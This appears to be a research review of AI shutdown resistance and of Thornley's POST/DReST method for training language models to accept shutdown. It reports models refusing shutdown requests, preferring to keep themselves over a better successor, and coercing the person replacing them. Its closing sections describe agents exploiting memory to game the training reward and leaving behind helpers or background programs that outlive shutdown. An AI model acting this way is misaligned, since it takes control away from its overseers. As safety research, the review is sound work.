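| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 16% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 1.1% | 4.0% |

The table gives rates of non-compliance. The 2026 figures are for Terminal-Bench, and Google's 2025 figure uses the stricter measure. On this comparison, xAI's models changed a great deal and OpenAI's had little room to improve. No one appears to have run the same test on both generations, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the change.

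A model that complies with a direct request may still not show restraint elsewhere. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always stopped when asked, but it took the shortcut in 16.7% of its runs in *Instrumental Choices*, where the limits were usually set out in policy documents.

### Stories and roles

The imitation explanation has experimental support, though not on shutdown. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Extra text about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, and extra text about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Training text about AI can therefore shape a model's behaviour without any calculation of which options the model would lose.

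Role-play may explain another result. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether to replace a deployed AI system with one that scored slightly better. Each model judged the same figures twice, once as the deployed system and once as its proposed successor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended keeping the old system in the first role but replacing it in the second 3.5% of the time, the lowest rate, and a version of Grok 4 without reasoning did so 77.7% of the time, the highest.

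A model that argues for whichever side the prompt assigns would produce the same reversal. More reasoning also reduced the effect, from 69.8% at low effort to 37.9% at high effort for GPT-OSS-20B. This drop is easier to explain if the models were playing a part and further thought drew their attention to the figures than if they were working out that replacement would frustrate their goals.

### Changing the horizon, the goal or the options

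*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) varied the horizon. Models chose a number from 1 to 3 and received that many points, but choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as a shutdown whose length was rated from 0 to 10. A model that avoids shutdown to protect future points should stop avoiding it when the prompt says that this is the final round.

This mostly did not happen. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided shutdown about as much as before, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the three points even less often in the final round. Mikaelson and colleagues see partial support for strategic reasoning in GPT-5, whose response to losing some of its capabilities was no longer statistically significant in that round. But the estimated effect barely changed, from −0.20 to −0.16, and the final-round condition had only a fifth as many samples, which is enough to explain the lost significance.

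This is weak evidence against the horizon mechanism in these models, because the shutdowns were hypothetical, the models answered with a single digit, and the original prompt did not state there would be further rounds.

In *ShutdownMod*, non-compliance rose from 0.3% to 1.2% as the request came later in SWE-bench runs, peaked in the middle on Terminal-Bench and stayed flat on SWE-chat. Even a clear trend would be hard to interpret as an effect of the horizon. An agent near the end has less work left to protect, but an agent that cares only about its task can still resist more at that point if it discounts future rewards. Suppose finishing is worth 10 to an agent, complying is worth 5, and each remaining step multiplies the value of finishing by 0.9. The agent stops with 20 steps left, when finishing is worth about 1.2, but carries on with one step left, when finishing is worth 9.

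In one of the six shutdown requests, the goal changed because the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the work. This request produced the least non-compliance in all three sources, as the theorems suggest it would if the model cares about the task. In the runs without a signature check, however, an order from a human overseer produced the least, although it contained no information about the value of the work. The cancellation may have reduced non-compliance just because it was an especially clear reason to stop.

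An Anthropic experiment, mentioned by a reader in the discussion of Rajamanoharan and Nanda, suggests the opposite. Most of the models tried to coerce the person responsible for replacing them, even though they had no explicit goal to protect and their replacement had the same goals. An agent that cared only about outcomes would have had little reason to do this if it believed the description of its successor, but some of the models wrote that they didn't believe it.

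None of these studies varied how many options shutdown removes. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's main runs, for example, the warning always arrived with the third problem, so the models had the same amount of work to lose each time. Testing whether the number of options matters would also require many different goals.

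## A training method moved from gridworlds to language models

Researchers have applied Elliott Thornley's proposal for training agents that accept shutdown, first in gridworlds and then to language models. The proposal responds to an earlier theorem of his, which Thorstad restates in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The theorem concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make it more or less likely that someone presses it. Under six conditions on how the agent chooses, it will always try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and always try to cause the press if it has the opposite preference. Thornley proposes training agents that have neither preference.

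### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to satisfy a condition called POST, short for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is one complete run of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before the agent is shut down. POST has two parts:

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
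- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

A coding agent that satisfied POST could prefer fixing a bug in 50 steps to breaking something in 50 steps. But it would have no preference between a 50-step run and a 500-step run, whatever it achieved in each.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as preferring X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and as lacking a preference if it would sometimes choose each. The definition doesn't depend on what happens inside the agent, so it applies to a table of numbers as easily as to a transformer. It fits language models less well because their output is usually sampled, so almost every choice involves some chance. Strictly, a model that extends its run 99.5% of the time would lack a preference for longer runs. In practice, the researchers measure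 how random the choice is.

Lacking a preference in this way is different from being indifferent. If an agent were indifferent between a short run and a long run, any improvement to the long run would make the agent prefer it to the short one. An agent that satisfies POST would still have no preference between the two, although it prefers the improved long run to the original. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, as Thornley intended, and no single utility function can describe them.

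### From POST to accepting shutdown

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses between lengths at random need not resist shutdown at random. An agent in the real world never chooses a length outright, they say, because each of its options is a lottery over many different lengths. They argue that POST, together with further conditions, leads to Neutrality, which means that the agent never gives up anything it values to shift probability from one length to another.

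For example, in a prompt from one of the later experiments, a model is drafting a speech and can spend some effort on delaying shutdown:

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Influence shutdown | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximised its expected score would influence shutdown. A neutral agent would not, because it compares the scores at each length separately, 4 with 3 and 9 with 8. Thornley also proves a result for a stronger condition, Neutrality+, which covers options that are better at one length and worse at another. Under Neutrality+, the agent adds up the utility it expects from each option at each length, without weighting the lengths by their probabilities, and chooses the option with the higher total.

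The most important further condition is that an agent with no preference between two lotteries will not give anything up to shift probability between them. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that violates this condition to a person who flips a coin to make a decision and then pays to bias the coin. The payment is pointless because the person could have chosen the favoured option for free. They expect training to remove such waste from any advanced agent, though they call the argument somewhat speculative.

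They also assume that for every way of resisting shutdown, the agent could instead allow shutdown and do at least as well at every length, and better at some. This is plausible if resisting means deceiving an overseer, which takes effort. It is less plausible for a coding agent that could resist by just carrying on, but would have to run an extra command and write a handover note to comply. If resisting doesn't make the agent do worse at any length, Neutrality doesn't rule it out.

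### A reward for varying the length

To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley and colleagues use a reward function called DReST (discounted reward for same-length trajectories). The agent plays the same environment many times in a row. In round i, its reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × (c ÷ m)

Here N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length as in the current round, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The variable m is the most the agent could collect at its chosen length, so without the λ factor, perfect play would earn 1 at every length.

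Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent chose the long run in the first two rounds. If it chooses the long run again, the formula multiplies its reward by 0.9^(2 − 1) = 0.9. If it switches to the short run, the factor is 0.9^(0 − 1), or about 1.11.

The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't switch lengths on purpose. It can only choose each length with some fixed probability. Over 32 rounds of perfect play, an agent that always chooses the same length earns about 15.9 in total, while one that randomises evenly earns about 32.7 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as possible at each. Randomising makes up for the missing memory, as it did for the agent in the three-cell corridor.

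They score agents on two measures, written in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words:

NEUTRALITY = −Σₗ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

USEFULNESS = Σₗ Pr(l) × (average coins collected at length l ÷ most possible at length l)

With two possible lengths, NEUTRALITY is 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length, 0.81 for one that splits its choices 75–25, and 1 for one that splits them evenly. USEFULNESS is 1 for any agent that collects as much as it can at each length it chooses.

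### From a table to deep networks

The first agents stored their policies in tables and learned with REINFORCE. In the main gridworld, a run ended after four steps unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Thornley and colleagues trained separate agents for each gridworld, so these results don't show whether the behaviour generalises.

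In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used the PPO and A2C algorithms to train deep networks on 976 small gridworlds, then tested them on 200 with held-out designs.

| Agent and reward | NEUTRALITY | USEFULNESS |
|---|---|---|
| Table, ordinary reward | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Table, DReST | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
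| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The deep networks randomised less evenly than the tabular agents. An agent with a NEUTRALITY of 0.75 in every gridworld would choose one length about 79% of the time. Like any other behaviour, randomising between lengths can fail to generalise, and the variety of the training gridworlds made a large difference. In a shorter PPO experiment, NEUTRALITY on the test set was 0.52 after training on 34 designs, and 0.81 when the training set also included rotated, reflected and shifted copies of them.

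DReST also made the deep networks more USEFUL on the test set, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. They suggest that random choices kept the agents from overfitting. The gain could also come from more tuning, since they tried 48 combinations of settings for PPO with DReST and only 18 for PPO with the ordinary reward. Or it could arise because USEFULNESS is measured only at the lengths each agent chooses, so an agent that always takes the long run may face a harder task than one that takes the short run half the time.

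Nobody can compute m exactly for real tasks. In another gridworld, Thornley and colleagues did not divide by m and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. NEUTRALITY remained above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so a rough estimate of m may be enough.

### Language models and multiple-choice shutdown

Cullen and colleagues first described their gridworlds in words to Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and gave it five courses of action to choose from. After DReST training, it chose the best long run on 436 of 1,000 test prompts and the best short run on the other 564. In another 100 prompts, the model could make a longer run more likely by influencing a human overseer, but it would then collect fewer coins at each length. A model trained on the ordinary reward did this 91% of the time, and the DReST model 47%. But choosing at random between two options would give about 50%,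 so training may have taught the DReST model to answer at random.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* provides a better test with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 2,048 training prompts describe jobs such as writing a policy memo. The model can stop at the default time or request extra runtime, and in each case it can deliver a better or a worse result. The researchers tested the models on 500 similar prompts about other kinds of tasks, and on another 500 like the speech example, in which the shutdown time is uncertain. None of the training prompts included that uncertainty.

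| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of choosing the longer run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| NEUTRALITY | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| USEFULNESS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Mean probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Prompts on which influencing shutdown was the likelier answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

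Random answering can't explain the fall in the probability of influencing shutdown, because both models ended well below 0.5. The models might instead have learned to avoid any option that affects shutdown. To check this, the researchers ran three controls with 200 prompts each:

| What influencing shutdown does | Qwen after training | Llama after training |
|---|---|---|
| Improves the score at each length | Favours it | Reluctant |
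| Leaves the score at each length unchanged | Close to indifferent | Reluctant |
| Lowers both the score at each length and the expected score | Weakly against it | Against it |

Qwen's choices fit Neutrality, while Llama's fit a simpler rule, such as not interfering with shutdown. A developer might be happy with that rule, but the argument from POST gives no reason to expect Llama to follow it in new situations. Llama's 0.23 is therefore weaker evidence for Thornley's proposal than Qwen's 0.30. Qwen's result on the last control is odd, since even an agent that only maximised its expected score should firmly reject an option that lowers that score.

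### What carried over

The DReST reward led tabular agents, deep networks and language models to vary the length of their runs while still choosing well at each length. The reason appears to be the same in all three cases, since each training algorithm adjusts the probabilities of actions according to reward, and DReST gives more reward for lengths the agent has chosen less often. Training set these probabilities directly, so the result did not depend on language models' poor ability to choose randomly when prompted to.

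The step from POST to Neutrality went straight from a proof to language models, because Thornley and colleagues left gridworlds with uncertain shutdown for future work. Taken strictly, the proof's conclusion is false for both models, because a neutral agent never gives something up to influence shutdown and Qwen still does so with probability 0.30. If Qwen had ten independent opportunities, it would take at least one about 97% of the time. At least one premise of the proof must therefore fail for these models, though the experiment doesn't identify which.

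Running the models at temperature zero would almost eliminate the problem, because influencing shutdown was rarely the more likely answer. But it would also eliminate the randomness that DReST had produced. The model would always choose whichever length was slightly more probable, so under Thornley's definition it would have a preference between lengths.

Neither version of the language-model experiment has all the controls it needs. The first compared DReST with ordinary reward training, but its result looks like what coin flipping would produce. The later one rules out coin flipping but compares the trained models only with the original models, so some of the improvement might come from further training on prompts of this kind, whatever the reward.

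The tests were also very different from an agent's actual work. The researchers read the probability of each option directly from the model instead of sampling answers. No shutdown took place, and the prompt stated every length, score and probability. A coding agent affects the length of its run through many separate actions and has to work out their consequences itself. If it reasons first, it may settle on a choice in its chain of thought before it gives an answer, and an even split learned on a single answer letter might disappear.

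In sample answers from the smaller Llama model, the explanations were only loosely connected to the choices. The model gave its choice first and then a reason. For the same prompt, it wrote in one sample that pressing the button was optimal and in another that pressing it would bring no immediate advantage. Each explanation presented the choice as the better one, although training had made the model choose between the two options at random.

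Cullen and colleagues plan to test DReST on agents in more complex environments, including Terminal-Bench, where *ShutdownMod* found the most non-compliance.

### Agents that remember

DReST works only if the agent can't observe or remember the lengths it chose in earlier rounds. The language models met this condition in training because each round presented the same prompt in a fresh context.

An agent that could remember would have a reason not to randomise. If it took the long run 16 times and then the short run 16 times, it would earn about 36.9 over the 32 rounds, compared with 32.7 for choosing at random. It would lose some reward while repeating the long run, but this would build up a larger bonus for the short run. Its choice in every round would be predictable, so DReST would no longer be training it to satisfy POST.

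A coding agent could acquire this kind of memory if its files persisted between rounds. It might also infer which round it was in from a clock or a job number. Developers would have to remove such clues and reset the agent's environment between rounds, and the tasks can take hours.

Memory is less obviously harmful after training, when there is no DReST reward to exploit. But the models learned to randomise only in fresh contexts. In a long session, the agent might see in the transcript that it asked for extra time an hour earlier. Language models that see their earlier random choices tend to avoid repeating them, so the agent might start to alternate. Whether it would also become more willing to give something up for a longer run is unknown. Researchers could test this by adding a record of earlier choices to the prompts about influencing shutdown.

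### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents worse at their jobs. He compares a POST agent to someone who reasons that they will either go to jail for tax evasion or not, that they will be richer either way if they don't pay their taxes, and that they therefore shouldn't pay. This person ignores that paying affects whether they go to jail. Similarly, an agent that does its best at each length ignores that it can affect the length.

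In Thorstad's example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, while a DReST agent does so only half the time. The DReST agent's loss grows without limit as the coins available in the longer run become more valuable, but it still collects at least half as much as the ordinary agent. With more than two lengths to choose from, it could lose a larger share.

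Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that USEFULNESS differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They chose this measure because an agent that simply maximised coins would have to prefer longer runs. They think that an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ would act roughly like a person who is certain they can't change when they will die, and that such a person can still do useful work. They have not yet tested whether neutral agents are useful in the ordinary sense.

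This reply makes the loss look smaller, but some loss remains whenever a longer run is worth some sacrifice. In the speech example, leaving shutdown alone lowers the expected score from 6.5 to 6.0. Or suppose a coding agent is running on a laptop with a low battery and would need a minute to plug it in. A neutral agent would not spend that minute just to keep running. The developers could reward it for plugging in the laptop regardless of how long the run lasted, but they would need to anticipate each case of this kind.

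Thorstad also doubts that the drawback is necessary. His dog would like to eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might want to continue by default but prefer to stop once someone asks. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and the agent may also care about doing what people want. Thornley's earlier theorem assumes that the agent doesn't mind whether it has tampered with the button, which rules out this second motive.

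Recent models that nearly always stop after a verified request behave much like Thorstad's dog. But Cullen and colleagues intend POST as a failsafe in case training fails to give an agent the right goals, including respect for what people want. The failsafe is useful only if POST is easier to instil than those goals. Cullen and colleagues think it may be, because POST is a simple condition and the length of a run is easy to observe and reward accurately. Llama's results count somewhat against this, since it scored almost perfectly on the kind of task it was trained for but still seems to have learned a rule other than POST.

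### Agents that create other agents

An agent that accepts its own shutdown could still leave behind another agent that doesn't. The proposal concedes that POST alone does not prevent this. If creating helpers improved the results at every trajectory length, a POST agent would create them.

They reply that exact copies of the agent would also be neutral. Making a capable agent that was not neutral would probably require a new training process, which would be hard to control and easier for people to watch for than every possible form of resistance. They also argue that a neutral agent would not sacrifice anything to hide its helpers, so people would probably notice them.

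The point about copies is less reassuring for language-model agents. A coding agent can get a helper by sending a prompt to another company's model, which may not have been trained with DReST. It can also start an ordinary program that keeps running after the agent has stopped. The argument about hiding applies however the agent gets its helpers, but it assumes that hiding them takes extra effort. A program that runs in the background, as long jobs normally do, may escape notice without extra effort. To test this, researchers could give a DReST-trained agent a task that helpers would speed up, shut the agent down partway through, and check what is still running.
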